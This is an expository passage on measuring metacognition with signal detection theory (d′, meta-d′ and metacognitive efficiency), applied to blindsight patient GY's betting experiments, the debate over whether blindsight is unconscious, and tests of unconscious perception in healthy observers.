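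Signal detection theory separates how well a person sees a pattern's tilt from any habit of favouring one answer. It assumes that each pattern produces evidence in the person's visual system that can be written as a single number, with negative numbers favouring "left" and positive numbers favouring "right". Because the nervous system is noisy, the same pattern produces a different number each time, and these numbers vary around an average in a bell-shaped normal distribution. The person answers "right" when the evidence is above a cutoff, called the criterion, and "left" when it is below. She makes a mistake when a left-tilted pattern produces evidence above the criterion or a right-tilted pattern produces evidence below it.

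The measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the two averages, divided by the standard deviation of the scatter. Nobody can observe the evidence directly, but Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, set out how to work back to d′ from the answers. The hit rate is the proportion of right-tilted patterns to which the person says "right". The false-alarm rate is the proportion of left-tilted patterns to which she also says "right". Then

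d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Half of the curve lies below its average, so z(0.50) = 0. About 69% lies below a point half a standard deviation above the average, so z(0.69) = 0.5, and similarly z(0.31) = −0.5.

Suppose a woman is judging whether patterns tilt left or right. Left-tilted patterns produce evidence with an average of −0.5 and right-tilted patterns an average of +0.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. She sets her criterion at zero, so she answers "right" when the evidence is positive and "left" when it is negative. She says "right" to 69% of the right-tilted patterns and 31% of the left-tilted ones, so she is correct 69% of the time. Her d′, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, is 1.

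Suppose she becomes reluctant to say "right" and moves her criterion up to 0.5. Her hit rate falls to 50% and her false-alarm rate to 16%, and she gets only 67% of her answers correct. But d′ is still 1, from 0 − (−1), because she sees the stripes as well as before and has only changed how she answers.

### Why an easier task makes confidence look better

Suppose the criterion is back at zero and the woman also reports her confidence, saying "sure" whenever the evidence is above 1 or below −1. When the pattern tilts right, the evidence is above 0 on 69% of trials, which are her correct answers, and above 1 on 31%, so she is sure of about 45% of her correct answers (31/69). The evidence is below 0 on the other 31% of trials, which are her errors, and below −1 on only 6.7%, so she is sure of about 22% of her errors (6.7/31). The figures for left-tilted patterns are the same.

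Her confidence is useful because she is right 82% of the time when she says "sure" and 61% of the time when she doesn't. It is also as good as it could be, because she bases it on all her evidence.

Now suppose the stripes are easier to see, so that the averages are −1 and +1 and d′ is 2, but she keeps the same rule. She gets 84% of her answers right, and she is sure of 59% of the correct ones and 14% of the errors. The gap between those two percentages has grown from 23 points to 45.

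The woman used all her evidence and followed the same rule in both cases, but an experimenter who looked only at this gap would conclude that her insight had nearly doubled. The gap grew because the stripes were clearer. With clearer stripes, the evidence behind a correct answer tends to lie further from zero, while the rare errors come mostly from evidence just on the wrong side of it.

A mask that hides a pattern also weakens its signal, which should make people's confidence a less reliable guide to their accuracy even if awareness contributes nothing. So a drop in reliability under masking doesn't by itself show that awareness improves people's judgments of their own accuracy.

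*How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) describes someone who performs at chance. Half her answers are correct, but only by luck, so she has no evidence about which half. Her confidence therefore can't track her accuracy, but that doesn't mean she is poor at self-monitoring.

Fleming and Lau apply the same reasoning to a well-known result from the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning, who found that the people who did worst on a variety of tests also misjudged their own performance the most. Kruger and Dunning concluded that incompetence also prevents people from recognising it. But people who are worse at a task should give noisier judgements of their own performance anyway, for the reason the woman with the stripes illustrates. Researchers also can't tell from a single overall rating whether someone fails to notice her mistakes or notices them but is reluctant to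 give herself a low mark. To separate these possibilities, they need a confidence report for every answer.

### Meta-d′ and metacognitive efficiency

Maniscalco and Lau (2012), in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, proposed a measure called meta-d′ that takes task performance into account. They imagine an ideal self-monitor who bases her confidence on exactly the same evidence as her answers. Meta-d′ is how good at the task this ideal person would need to be to produce the real person's confidence ratings. It has the same units as d′, so the two can be compared directly.

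A computer program searches for the value of meta-d′ and the confidence thresholds that best predict how often each confidence rating followed a correct answer or an error. It keeps the criterion for choosing an answer in the same relative position as the person's actual criterion. With four confidence levels, there are three ways to divide "high" from "low" confidence, and the program fits all three together.

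The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is metacognitive efficiency. An efficiency of 1 means that the person's confidence is as informative as her performance allows, and an efficiency of 0.7 means that it is as informative as an ideal self-monitor's would be with 70% of her d′. Here are the woman's two sets of results alongside those of two other people:

| Person | d′ | Correct | Sure when right | Sure when wrong | Meta-d′ | Efficiency |
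|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal self-monitor, faint stripes | 1 | 69% | 45% | 22% | 1 | 1 |
| Ideal self-monitor, clear stripes | 2 | 84% | 59% | 14% | 2 | 1 |
| Poor self-monitor, clear stripes | 2 | 84% | 45% | 22% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Random rater, faint stripes | 1 | 69% | 38% | 38% | 0 | 0 |

The poor self-monitor does the task as well as the woman with the clear stripes, but her confidence is only as informative as that of the woman with the faint stripes. The random rater is as accurate as the woman with the faint stripes and says "sure" just as often, but chooses at random when to say it. If metacognition required awareness of the stimulus, people who discriminated a stimulus without being aware of it should look like the random rater, with a d′ above zero and a meta-d′ of zero.

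Metacognition can be inefficient when confidence relies on a noisier copy of the evidence than the answer does. In the 2014 chapter, Maniscalco and Lau simulated ten million trials for an observer with a d′ of 2. They added extra noise, with a standard deviation of 1, to the evidence used for confidence but not to the evidence used for the answer. The observer's d′ stayed at 2, but her meta-d′ was 1.07. In a visual task that Maniscalco and Lau reported in 2012, real people's metacognitive sensitivity was close to the ideal, though significantly below it.

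Meta-d′ can also be higher than d′. Fleming (2017), in *HMeta-d*, lists several ways this could happen. A person might keep processing the picture after answering, or know something else about her performance, such as that she was distracted. Someone who presses the wrong button and realises it at once has better information for her confidence rating than she had for her answer.

### Separating insight from boldness

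The woman said "sure" when the evidence was more than 1 away from zero, but that threshold was arbitrary. Two other people could see the faint stripes exactly as she does and use different thresholds. The bold one says "sure" when the evidence is more than 0.5 from zero, so he says it for 72% of his correct answers and 51% of his errors. The timid one says it only when the evidence is more than 2 from zero, so he says it for 10% of his correct answers and 2% of his errors. Their metacognitive biases differ greatly, but they have the same insight because each uses all his evidence.

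Two older ways of scoring confidence make one person appear to have more insight than the other, although meta-d′ is 1 for both. The first correlates confidence with accuracy across trials. The correlation is 0.20 for the bold person and 0.14 for the timid one, so the bold person appears to have more insight. The second applies the formula for d′ to confidence, subtracting z of the proportion of errors that the person was sure of from z of the proportion of correct answers that the person was sure of. This gives 0.56 for the bold person and 0.75 for the timid one, so the timid person appears to have more insight.

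The borrowed formula fails because it assumes that the evidence behind correct answers and the evidence behind errors both follow bell curves. If the evidence from each stimulus follows a bell curve, neither of these can, because the criterion cuts through both stimulus curves. In *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models*, Barrett, Dienes and Seth (2013) found that for an ideal self-monitor with a d′ of 1, the formula could give 0.40 or 0.95 depending only on where the person placed the criteria, even without unusually high or low rates. It typically gave the highest scores to people who were almost never sure.

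The simplest measure of bias is the average confidence rating, or the proportion of answers that a person calls "sure". When people rate their confidence as a percentage, the experimenter can also check whether they are overconfident. Fleming and Lau give the example of someone who rates every correct answer in a quiz as 90% likely to be right and every error as 80% likely. She gets 60% right but expects to get 86%, so she is badly overconfident, even though her ratings perfectly separate her right answers from her wrong ones.

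Whether to remove bias, a person's overall level of confidence, from the data depends on the research question. People can easily change their bias at will, and it gets in the way when an experimenter wants to know whether they can recognise their mistakes. But bias may be relevant when the question is whether a person's overall confidence reflects how much she consciously sees.

### The limits of meta-d′

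Meta-d′ relies on the assumptions of signal detection theory, and the usual version assumes that the evidence varies equally for both stimuli. This is more plausible when people have to tell left from right than when they have to say whether anything was there, because a faint pattern may produce more variable evidence than a blank screen. Experimenters can analyse "yes, I saw it" and "no, I didn't" answers separately, but Maniscalco and Lau found that the results can be ambiguous. When they simulated people whose evidence was more variable for one stimulus, a model in which people had better insight into one kind of answer fitted the data well. A model with unequal variability also fitted simulated data from people who did have better insight into one kind of answer. So if people's confidence is much less informative when they say they saw nothing, researchers can't tell from the ratings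 alone whether people have less insight into those answers or the evidence varies more for one stimulus.

On the web page that distributes the software, *Type 2 signal detection theory analysis using meta-d'*, Maniscalco recommends assuming that the internal evidence for the two kinds of stimulus is equally variable, unless the experimenter has measured the variability without using confidence ratings, for instance by changing how often each stimulus appears or the reward for each kind of answer.

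Meta-d′ describes how well a person judges her own accuracy but doesn't explain it. She may score badly because the evidence for her confidence is noisy, or because she means something different by "sure" from one trial to the next, even if the evidence is fine. Both lower meta-d′, so researchers can't tell from the score which one is responsible.

Noise is a more practical problem, because the z formula is very sensitive to proportions near 0 or 1. Going from 50% to 52% changes z by 0.05, but going from 97% to 99% changes it by about 0.45. If a person makes few errors and is hardly ever sure of them, their meta-d′ may depend on one or two trials. Barrett and colleagues simulated people with the same underlying ability who each completed 50 trials, and found that meta-d′ varied more from person to person than d′ did. Average estimates were also too high or too low, depending on how strictly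 the researchers excluded people with extreme results. In an example with 300 trials per person, the average error was roughly zero.

Few people can sit through many hundreds of trials, and patients with brain damage may manage far fewer. Fleming's HMeta-d method partly solves this problem by estimating the efficiency of each person and of the whole group at the same time. If a patient has completed only 40 trials, her own estimate is very uncertain, so it has little influence on the group's, while the group's results pull hers towards a more typical value. The method also works for someone who was never sure of a wrong answer, whereas older procedures have to add a small artificial count to that person's data. In Fleming's simulations, it did better than the standard methods when data were scarce. It helps most in comparing groups, such as patients and healthy volunteers. It can't add to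 the information in a patient's own trials about her, and it still relies on the model's assumptions about the evidence.

### How the available measures compare

Dividing by d′ is meant to remove the influence of task performance, but in theory this works only if the model is right. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, tested this using the Confidence Database, a public collection of experiments with both answers and confidence ratings. In data from 6,912 people, no measure then in use appeared to be independent of performance.

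*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compares 17 measures using six large datasets from the same collection. Five are not corrected for performance: meta-d′, two kinds of correlation, the average difference in confidence between right and wrong answers, and the area under a curve that shows how well confidence separates the two. For each of these, Rahnev calculated what an ideal self-monitor would have scored, then made two corrected versions, one by dividing by that score and the other by subtracting it. The last two come from explicit models of how confidence goes wrong. Meta-noise represents how much a person's confidence thresholds vary from trial to trial, and meta-uncertainty represents how unsure the person is about the reliability of their own evidence.

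Rahnev first checked that the measures respond to insight by lowering confidence by one point on a few correct trials and raising it by one point on a few errors. All 17 scores fell. In one dataset, altering 6% of the trials reduced the average meta-d′ from 1.14 to 0.72. Meta-uncertainty was clearly the noisiest measure, and the other 16 were about equally precise.

He then tested whether the scores changed when they shouldn't, by comparing easy and difficult versions of the same task and by recoding the ratings to imitate people with higher or lower overall confidence. The table gives the effects as Cohen's d, the size of a difference relative to the spread in the data. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

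| Kind of measure | Effect of an easier task | Effect of higher overall confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected, including meta-d′ | +1.34 to +2.95 | −0.61 to +0.81 |
| Ratios, including meta-d′/d′ | −0.39 to −0.11 | 0.00 to +0.42 |
| Differences, including meta-d′ − d′ | −0.58 to −0.30 | +0.10 to +0.43 |
| Meta-noise | −0.29 | −0.21 |
| Meta-uncertainty | +0.06 | +0.27 |

As the worked example predicts, the uncorrected measures make people seem to have far more insight when the task is easy. Subtraction overcorrects, making them seem to have less insight on easier tasks, and the ratios overcorrect by a smaller amount. For meta-d′/d′, the effect of an easier task was −0.18 and the effect of higher confidence was +0.27. Rahnev found no strong effect of preferring one answer over the other, but the experiment he used to test this had only ten participants.

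The measures worked much less well as descriptions of individuals. When Rahnev split a person's trials into odd and even ones, the two scores agreed well if they were based on at least 100 trials, and poorly with 50. But when people came back on another day, their scores often changed. Even with 400 trials, meta-d′/d′ had a test–retest reliability of only 0.42, where 1 means perfect agreement, compared with 0.84 for d′. Average confidence was above 0.86 however few trials he used. *Reliable, rapid, and remote measurement of metacognitive bias* reports a similar value for average confidence, 0.86, among 120 volunteers who played a short perceptual game 15 times over eight weeks. So a person's general level of confidence seems to be a stable trait, but their efficiency on one day is a rather poor guide to their efficiency on another. Rahnev's retest figures come from a single dataset of 70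 people, though he notes that a smaller study of meta-d′/d′ also found low reliability. Day-to-day variation does less harm to experiments that compare two conditions within the same person, as much of the research on awareness does.

Rahnev concludes that no measure is perfect and that none clearly beats meta-d′/d′, which should remain the default. He advises researchers to use more than one measure, and particularly to repeat analyses with meta-noise, since higher confidence raises meta-d′/d′ and lowers meta-noise. A result found with both measures is unlikely to come from bias. He also recommends keeping difficulty constant, because when easy and hard trials are mixed, people can be sure on the easy ones and unsure on the hard ones, which inflates their scores. He warns against assuming that a ratio below 1 means that information was lost before reaching a separate metacognitive system,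 because mixed difficulty and unstable thresholds can also change the ratio.

People usually feel more confident about what they consciously see, and higher confidence by itself raises meta-d′/d′ slightly. If meta-d′/d′ is slightly higher for conscious than for unconscious perception, the gap could therefore be an artefact of this confidence difference, but a large gap probably isn't.

Very faint stimuli are a more serious difficulty, because when d′ is close to zero, a small error in estimating it can change the ratio a lot. Suppose a person's d′ and meta-d′ for a barely visible shape are both 0.2, giving an efficiency of 1. If the estimate of d′ is off by 0.1, which is common even after several hundred trials, the ratio could come out as 2 or as 0.67. Rahnev advises aiming for a d′ above 1, or about 69% correct, but experiments on unconscious perception often need stimuli that people can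 barely discriminate. For those experiments, he suggests checking the result with both an uncorrected measure and the difference between meta-d′ and d′, since an easier task pushes them in opposite directions. Fleming and Lau point out that experimenters can also match performance and then compare the uncorrected measures.

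## Do blindsight patients lose track of their own accuracy?

To match performance, researchers need a stimulus that people discriminate well but say they don't see. The best-known examples come from blindsight. Scientific American describes a patient, DB, who had to say in which of two periods a pattern had appeared. He was right 87% of the time when the pattern was in his blind field, but no better than chance when it was in his sighted field. He found the sighted trials hard, but said of the blind ones, "No problem, I'm just guessing."

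DB's remark shows that he badly underestimated his accuracy, which is a metacognitive bias. It doesn't show whether he could distinguish his right guesses from his wrong ones. To find out, researchers need to collect a confidence report on every trial and compare those reports with the ones a patient gives for things he does see.

### The argument over matching performance

Michel's argument in *Consciousness doesn't do that* starts from the familiar problem that nearly every way of making a stimulus unseen also weakens the signal. Harder tasks need stronger signals, so a weakened signal will impair hard tasks and spare easy ones, whether or not consciousness does anything. Michel says he could match an Olympic weightlifter at 20 grams and would fall behind only with heavy weights.

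One of Michel's cases is a kind of learning called trace conditioning. If a tone regularly comes before a puff of air to the eye, people start to blink at the tone. They learn this easily when the tone lasts until the puff. When a gap separates the two, distracted people tend not to learn it, and many researchers have inferred that bridging the gap requires awareness of the connection. But distracted people fail even when the experimenter has told them about the connection, and trace conditioning can occur during sleep and under anaesthesia. Michel attributes the failure to distraction weakening the signal from the tone, which matters more in the harder version with the gap.

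In the discussion beneath *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, Michel says he could easily design an experiment that found no unconscious Pavlovian conditioning, although there is good evidence that it exists, by making the stimulus barely visible and following it with a strong mask. An experiment could appear to show that metacognition needs awareness in the same way, because confidence can't track accuracy when people perform close to chance.

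Schwitzgebel objects that matching performance may remove part of consciousness itself. He illustrates this with height and bone length, and also with extraversion. Energy is one facet of extraversion, though some energetic people aren't sociable. A researcher studying whether extraverts are more likeable at work would be wrong to compare only people with equal energy, because that would remove part of the trait. Schwitzgebel also thinks it is circular to use results from matched experiments to argue against global workspace theory, because matching is safe only if that theory is false.

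Consciousness might help with some task by improving discrimination, in which case comparing only conditions with equal discrimination would underestimate what consciousness does. Similarly, education raises income partly by getting people into better-paid occupations, so comparing only people in the same occupation underestimates its effect. Michel replies that this simple causal chain makes predictions that fail. Good discrimination shouldn't occur without consciousness, but in blindsight it does. More consciousness should improve discrimination, but sometimes it doesn't. Better discrimination should never hurt performance, but one patient got worse at pointing to the opposite side from a pattern as the pattern became stronger. And some learning that should depend on consciousness happens without it.

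In the discussion, the philosopher David Chalmers suggested that these dissociations are compatible with many models. Signal strength might typically produce consciousness, which might typically make planning possible, and a few exceptions wouldn't refute that. Michel answered that this defense depends entirely on the word "typically", and that nobody knows what typically happens. Michel did agree with Chalmers that his title went further than his argument, which shows only that the evidence so far doesn't establish that consciousness does these things.

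Lau thinks the comparison with height fails because the gap in blindsight is so large. Patients deny seeing things that they identify correctly 80–90% of the time. Schwitzgebel responds by imagining a few people who have plastic frames instead of long bones. They could reach high shelves, but bone length would still make up most of everyone else's height. Blindsight patients may likewise discriminate in some unusual way that tells us little about ordinary vision.

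This is a good reply, and it limits what any patient can show about healthy people. But overcontrol mostly hides real differences, and the most important experiment on metacognition in blindsight found a difference.

### How GY bet

GY, the most studied blindsight patient, lost almost all of the primary visual cortex in his left hemisphere in a traffic accident when he was eight. He says he can no longer see anything on his right. He can still press keys to distinguish stationary patterns there, while saying he has no visual experience of them.

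In 2007, Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey asked GY to make visual judgements and bet 1 or 2 units on each. He was right on 70% of detection trials but made the best wager on only 48% (reported in Ian Phillips, *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*). The experimenters concluded that he hadn't been aware that his decisions were correct.

There is a simpler explanation, which Aaron Schurger and Shlomi Sher proposed: most people mind losing money more than they enjoy winning it. Suppose GY felt 60% sure of an answer. Staking 2 units would gain him 0.4 units on average, and staking 1 would gain him 0.2, so he should stake 2. But if a loss feels twice as bad as an equal win feels good, staking 2 is worth

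(0.6 × 2) − 2 × (0.4 × 2) = −0.4

to him, and staking 1 is worth −0.2. He will stake 1, although he knows that he is probably right. A person who feels losses this strongly should bet high only when he is more than two-thirds sure.

Another weakness of the scheme is that a man who is right 70% of the time makes the most money by staking 2 on every trial, which requires no insight into which answers are right. Optimal betting therefore wouldn't have shown that GY could monitor himself, and poor betting may show only that he didn't notice the best strategy. Colin Clifford and colleagues also showed that a signal detection model could reproduce GY's results while using the same evidence for the answer and the bet. Persaud (2009), in *Post-decision wagering*, replied that GY must then have used that evidence well for the answer and badly for the bet, and argued that this is hard to explain unless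 he lacked awareness, but loss aversion explains it quite easily.

Anil Seth made a more basic criticism in *Post-decision wagering measures metacognitive content, not sensory consciousness*. He argued that a bet expresses a second-order judgement, what someone thinks of their own answer, and does not directly measure awareness. Wagering alone therefore cannot test the metacognition hypothesis, which also requires a separate measure of what GY saw.

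Persaud and colleagues compared the sighted and blind fields of the blindsight patient GY at matched accuracy in *Awareness-related activity in prefrontal and parietal cortices in blindsight* (2011). Thorat and Chopra (2026) describe the design in *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness*. GY judged whether a vertical grating (a patch of stripes) was above or below a horizontal one, with both gratings in the same field. The researchers adjusted the contrast until he was about equally accurate in the two fields, which meant showing faint gratings in the sighted field and strong ones in the blind field. In some blocks he reported whether he had seen the gratings. In others he could either stake money on his answer or take a 50:50 coin flip, which replaced the option of a smaller bet.

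| | Sighted field | Blind field |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 76% | 79% |
| Trials on which he reported seeing the gratings | 43% | 3% |
| Trials on which he backed his answer | 66% | 69% |
| Correlation between backing an answer and being right | .52 | .30 |
| Right answers that he backed (calculated) | 80% | 76% |
| Errors that he backed (calculated) | 22% | 42% |

The last two rows follow from the figures above them, if they are ordinary correlations across trials. GY bet on his right answers about equally often in both fields, but he bet on nearly twice as many of his errors in the blind field. On the trials where he took the coin flip, his own answer would have been right about 45% of the time in the sighted field and about 61% in the blind field, so taking the coin flip reduced his expected winnings only in the blind field.

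Thorat and Chopra report a second comparison, restricted to certain contrasts, in which GY was more accurate in the blind field. The correlation was still higher in the sighted field (.45 against .25), so the gap didn't depend on the sighted side being a little easier. The researchers also scanned his brain during the matched task and found more activity in prefrontal and parietal areas when the gratings were in the sighted field. They suggest that this might reflect better metacognition.

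So awareness and good self-monitoring went together in GY at equal accuracy, as the improvement claim predicts. But his blind-field performance looks less like a failure of metacognition when compared with that of an ideal self-monitor. With GY's accuracy and betting rate in the blind field, an ideal self-monitor would back 76% of correct answers and 42% of errors, the same as he did. With his sighted-field accuracy and betting rate, the figures would be 73% and 43%, but GY did much better, at 80% and 22%. This suggests that his blind-field bets were about as good as his evidence allowed, and that the difference arose because his sighted-field bets were exceptionally good. This is only a rough check, because the calculation uses rounded figures and assumes the simplest signal detection model.

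GY may have bet better in his sighted field because he saw the gratings on some trials and not on others. If he was always right when he saw them, he needed to be right on only 58% of the other trials to reach 76% overall. Whether he had seen anything would then be an excellent guide to whether to bet. This could be a real contribution of awareness to metacognition. It could also be the effect Rahnev warned about, in which mixing easy and hard trials makes confidence look more insightful. If the signal varied more from trial to trial in the sighted field, GY's bets would improve there whether or not awareness helped.

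The correlation of .30 also bears on the claim that metacognition requires awareness. It is well above zero, although GY said he saw the gratings on only 3% of blind-field trials. Those few trials can't explain it, because they would have produced a correlation of only about .01 even if he had been right and had backed his answer on every one. Unless his reports of not seeing were wrong, GY had some insight into his judgements about things he wasn't aware of.

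### What one patient can show

If GY really was unaware of the gratings, his case alone shows that a person can discriminate well, and track their accuracy to some extent, without awareness. Comparing the two sides of his visual field is also better than comparing a patient with a healthy volunteer, because timidity or laziness would affect his responses on both sides.

But the two sides of GY's visual field differ in much more than awareness. To match performance, the gratings had to be much stronger on the blind side, and Morales, Chiang and Lau (2015), in *Controlling for performance capacity confounds in neuroimaging studies of conscious awareness*, warn that when the stimuli differ, processing before and after perception may differ too. They also point out that this method depends on one rare patient. GY's brain reorganised itself after childhood, and he has a small lesion in the right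 parietal cortex whose importance is unclear. He has also taken part in a great many experiments and knows which side is supposed to be blind. Any of these might affect how he bets.

Testing other patients would help, especially patients injured as adults who had never heard of blindsight. Thorat and Chopra looked for experiments that compare aware and unaware use of the same information while controlling for the amount of information. They concluded that the evidence on metacognition comes mainly from this one study of GY.

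### How damage could separate answers from confidence

In 2012 Yoshiaki Ko and Hakwan Lau proposed a model that links blindsight with metacognition. Its central idea, as Michel and Lau describe it in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, is that visual activity falls but the standard for judging it doesn't. Lau's theory of reality monitoring involves the same miscalibration.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this could explain. Before the damage, a blank screen produces activity that averages 0 and a shape produces activity that averages 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The person says "I see something" when the activity is above 1, so he reports 84% of the shapes. The damage then reduces all the activity to a quarter. The averages are now 0 and 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.25, so d′ is still 2. If his criterion stays at 1, he reports only about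 2% of the shapes and denies seeing the rest. But if he has to choose which of two periods contained a shape, he can pick the one with more activity and be right 92% of the time.

The patient's confidence should fall too. If he still feels sure only when the activity is high by his old standard, he will feel that he is guessing on almost every trial, whether he is right or wrong. This sounds like DB but doesn't fit GY, who bet as often on the blind side as on the sighted side and so must have lowered his standard for betting.

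Michel and Lau suggest that a patient who lowers his criterion on purpose may not hold it steady. People normally say "yes" when they see something, which keeps their criterion steady. A patient who sees nothing has to work out where to put it, and he may put it in a different place on every trial. Suppose the man in the example aims for the ideal criterion of 0.25 but typically misses by 0.25 in either direction. His d′ when he says whether a shape is there will appear to be 1.4 instead of 2. He will still be right 92% of the time when he chooses between two periods, because that task needs no criterion. Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey found this gap between the two tasks in GY for stationary stimuli but not for moving ones. GY sometimes reports being aware of movement on his blind side, so the difference fits the idea that seeing steadies the criterion. An unsteady criterion for betting would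 also make a patient's bets less informative.

Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues (2023), in *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, trained artificial neural networks to classify images, such as handwritten digits, and to estimate the probability that each classification was correct. The images varied in contrast and visual noise. To imitate damage to the primary visual cortex, the researchers multiplied the activity in each network's first layer by 0.01. The damaged networks still classified images well (high d′), but their confidence was low and unrelated to whether they were right (meta-d′ of about zero). In undamaged networks, meta-d′ was about equal to d′.

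The researchers ruled out a trivial explanation for this. With the old cutoffs between "low" and "high" confidence, every answer from a damaged network might have counted as low, and meta-d′ would automatically have been zero. So they set new cutoffs based on the confidence each kind of network produced, and right and wrong answers still had the same spread of confidence.

Webb and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows exactly how badly metacognition suffers in blindsight, and that some data put meta-d′ above zero. GY's .30 is an example. Their model can also produce that milder pattern, so its fit to the data is a weak test. A more serious problem for the metacognition hypothesis is that nothing in the networks represents awareness. When the researchers scaled down the early activity, confidence stopped tracking accuracy. GY's brain damage might likewise have disrupted his confidence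 separately from his awareness. Lau's theory links the two more closely, because it has a single mechanism for judging whether a signal is reliable, and poor calibration of that mechanism could impair both. The simulations are compatible with either explanation.

### Whether blindsight is unconscious at all

All this assumes that GY doesn't see the gratings, but Phillips thinks he does. On this view, blindsight is very poor and unusual conscious vision, and patients don't report it because they set a strict standard for saying that they see something. The man in the example who reports 2% of shapes and picks the right period 92% of the time would be an ordinary, over-cautious observer. On most trials he would have an experience too faint for him to call seeing.

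Phillips has evidence that blindsight patients do set a strict standard for saying they see something. Azzopardi and Cowey found that GY was very reluctant to say "yes" when asked whether a stimulus was present, but had almost no bias when he chose between two periods. Patients' reports also depend on how the question is worded. When Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth flashed bright spots in GY's blind field and told him to press a key when he saw something, he hardly ever pressed it. When they told him to press it when he was aware of something, he responded across large parts of the supposedly blind area. Weiskrantz had reported a similar patient, EY, who was densely blind when asked about seeing but had almost full visual fields when asked about awareness. In one experiment with flashed black circles, GY was 98% and 97% correct at two locations, reported awareness on 65% and 62% of those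 trials, and described himself as "seeing a lot".

Phillips also denies that matched performance shows matched vision. Two people may both know that a traffic light means stop, though one is colour-blind and goes by the position of the lamp, while the other can't recognise shapes and goes by the colour. They give the same answers but have very different experiences. Likewise, GY's two fields could give him equally good evidence about the gratings in different forms, one of which he is happy to call seeing.

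Phillips thinks the bets may show loss aversion, or a failure to notice that always betting on one's own answer is the best strategy, since it never does worse than the coin. Even a true loss of metacognitive sensitivity would prove little, because people with normal sight also fall short of the ideal. Information may fade between the answer and the bet, or extra noise may enter, and neither requires unconscious vision.

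Michel and Lau's response about loss aversion is convincing. GY backed his answers on 66% of trials in one field and 69% in the other, so he was no more cautious on the blind side. They go too far in adding that he couldn't tell trial by trial when he was doing well there, because a correlation of .30 means that he could to some extent. They also argue that if his experience were merely strange, he should have learned to use it after years of living with it and taking part in experiments, as people learn to use devices that turn images into sound or touch. This argument is much weaker if his blind-field bets were already about as good as his evidence allowed.

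Michel and Lau make a stronger case about what GY is aware of. They accept that some patients have some awareness of some stimuli. But sensing that something has happened doesn't tell a person whether the stripes were vertical, and GY's answers were about the stripes. He may have learned to notice a side effect of an unseen stimulus, such as a small movement of his own eyes. Stoerig and Barth tried and failed to find something in his sighted field that looked like the stationary stimuli in his blind field. He called everything he could see on the sighted side "visual", and therefore not a match. Michel and Lau also cite a patient, tested by Chiara Mazzi and colleagues, who reported awareness on more than half of the trials while performing at chance in four tasks out of five. Reports like these seem to have little to do with the information that patients use.

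Phillips and Michel and Lau disagree most deeply about what a strict criterion means. Phillips treats it as a rule about reporting, so a person may consciously see something and still say "no". Michel and Lau think perception also has its own criterion, below which activity produces no experience at all. This would explain why random brain activity doesn't constantly make us see faint objects. They point to illusions in which the criterion seems to move because how things appear has changed. In one, sounds change how many flashes people see, and this shows up as a change of criterion even though people are no more or less willing to answer. They add that if every criterion effect were just a matter of reporting, awareness could never differ between two conditions with equal sensitivity, whatever the experiments found.

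Phillips reasonably replies that positing one conscious signal and one criterion is simpler than positing two of either. He also predicts that, for a given standard of reporting, awareness and performance should rise and fall together. Semir Zeki and Dominic ffytche's *The Riddoch syndrome* (1998) reports such a correlation in GY, which gives Phillips some support. But they also found that GY's awareness varied a great deal at the same level of discrimination, which gives some support to the other side.

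If Phillips is right, the 2011 experiment compared clear conscious vision with unclear conscious vision. GY's bets would still show that clearer experience goes with better self-monitoring at equal accuracy, but they would not show whether metacognition can occur without awareness, because he was aware on both sides. If Michel and Lau are right, GY was unaware of the gratings on his blind side, yet his bets carried some information about his accuracy. That is hard to reconcile with Michel's suggestion that confidence judgements can't draw on signals the discriminator never receives. Michel could reply that GY relied on a learned cue, such as his eye movements, and not on the visual signal itself. To test this, researchers would have to record GY's eye movements while he bet and see whether they predicted which answers he bet on.

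## Can people with healthy sight discriminate without any sense of being right?

Studying one patient whose brain reorganised after a childhood accident can't settle whether awareness helps people judge their own accuracy. If people with healthy sight could also discriminate stimuli without any sense of being right, researchers could test the question on many volunteers and vary the stimulus while the brain stayed the same.

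Kolb and Braun reported such a case in 1995. They showed observers a textured display in which one region differed from the rest, and hid the difference by laying a complementary texture over it, for example one that moved the opposite way. Observers could still reliably locate the region, but their confidence did not predict whether they were right. Kolb and Braun took this to mean that the observers were unaware of the difference.

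*Who's afraid of response bias?* (Peters, Ro and Lau, 2016) cites failed attempts to repeat the result by Morgan and colleagues in 1997 and by Robichaud and Stelmach in 2003. The original finding may have arisen because people find a long rating scale hard to use consistently. Someone who is only vaguely aware of a pattern may choose her ratings partly at random, so her confidence doesn't follow her accuracy even though she has some idea of what she saw.

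Experiments that ask "did you see it?" face the problem Phillips raised about GY, that a person may have a faint experience and still say no. According to *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness*, many reported cases of unconscious perception disappear when people can choose between several grades of clarity, though some may still be real. In an informal survey of specialists by Megan Peters and Hakwan Lau, 94% believed in subliminal processing, but 64% didn't think anyone had demonstrated it convincingly.

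### Betting against a blank

In *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes*, Peters and Lau avoided both problems by never asking people how sure they were or whether they had seen anything. Each trial had two parts. In one, a patch of stripes tilting left or right appeared for less than a twentieth of a second, with patches of visual noise before and after it as masks. The other had the same masks but a blank in place of the stripes. Participants reported a tilt for each part and bet on the answer they trusted more.

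Participants could only guess the answer for the blank part. They didn't know this, because the researchers told them that both parts contained stripes and that one pattern might be harder to make out. They earned a point for each tilt they identified correctly and another for betting on a correct answer. Nine people did 2,600 trials each, with stripes that ranged from almost impossible to very easy to make out.

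If people could discriminate the stripes with no sense of being right, a correct answer would feel the same as a guess about the blank. At some contrast, they would then get the tilt right well over half the time but bet on the real stripes only half the time. Peters and Lau found no such contrast. As soon as people did better than chance at the tilt, they also did better than chance with their bets. Results were very similar when three participants returned for a second version, in which they knew about the blank, gave both tilts before betting and got feedback on their bets.

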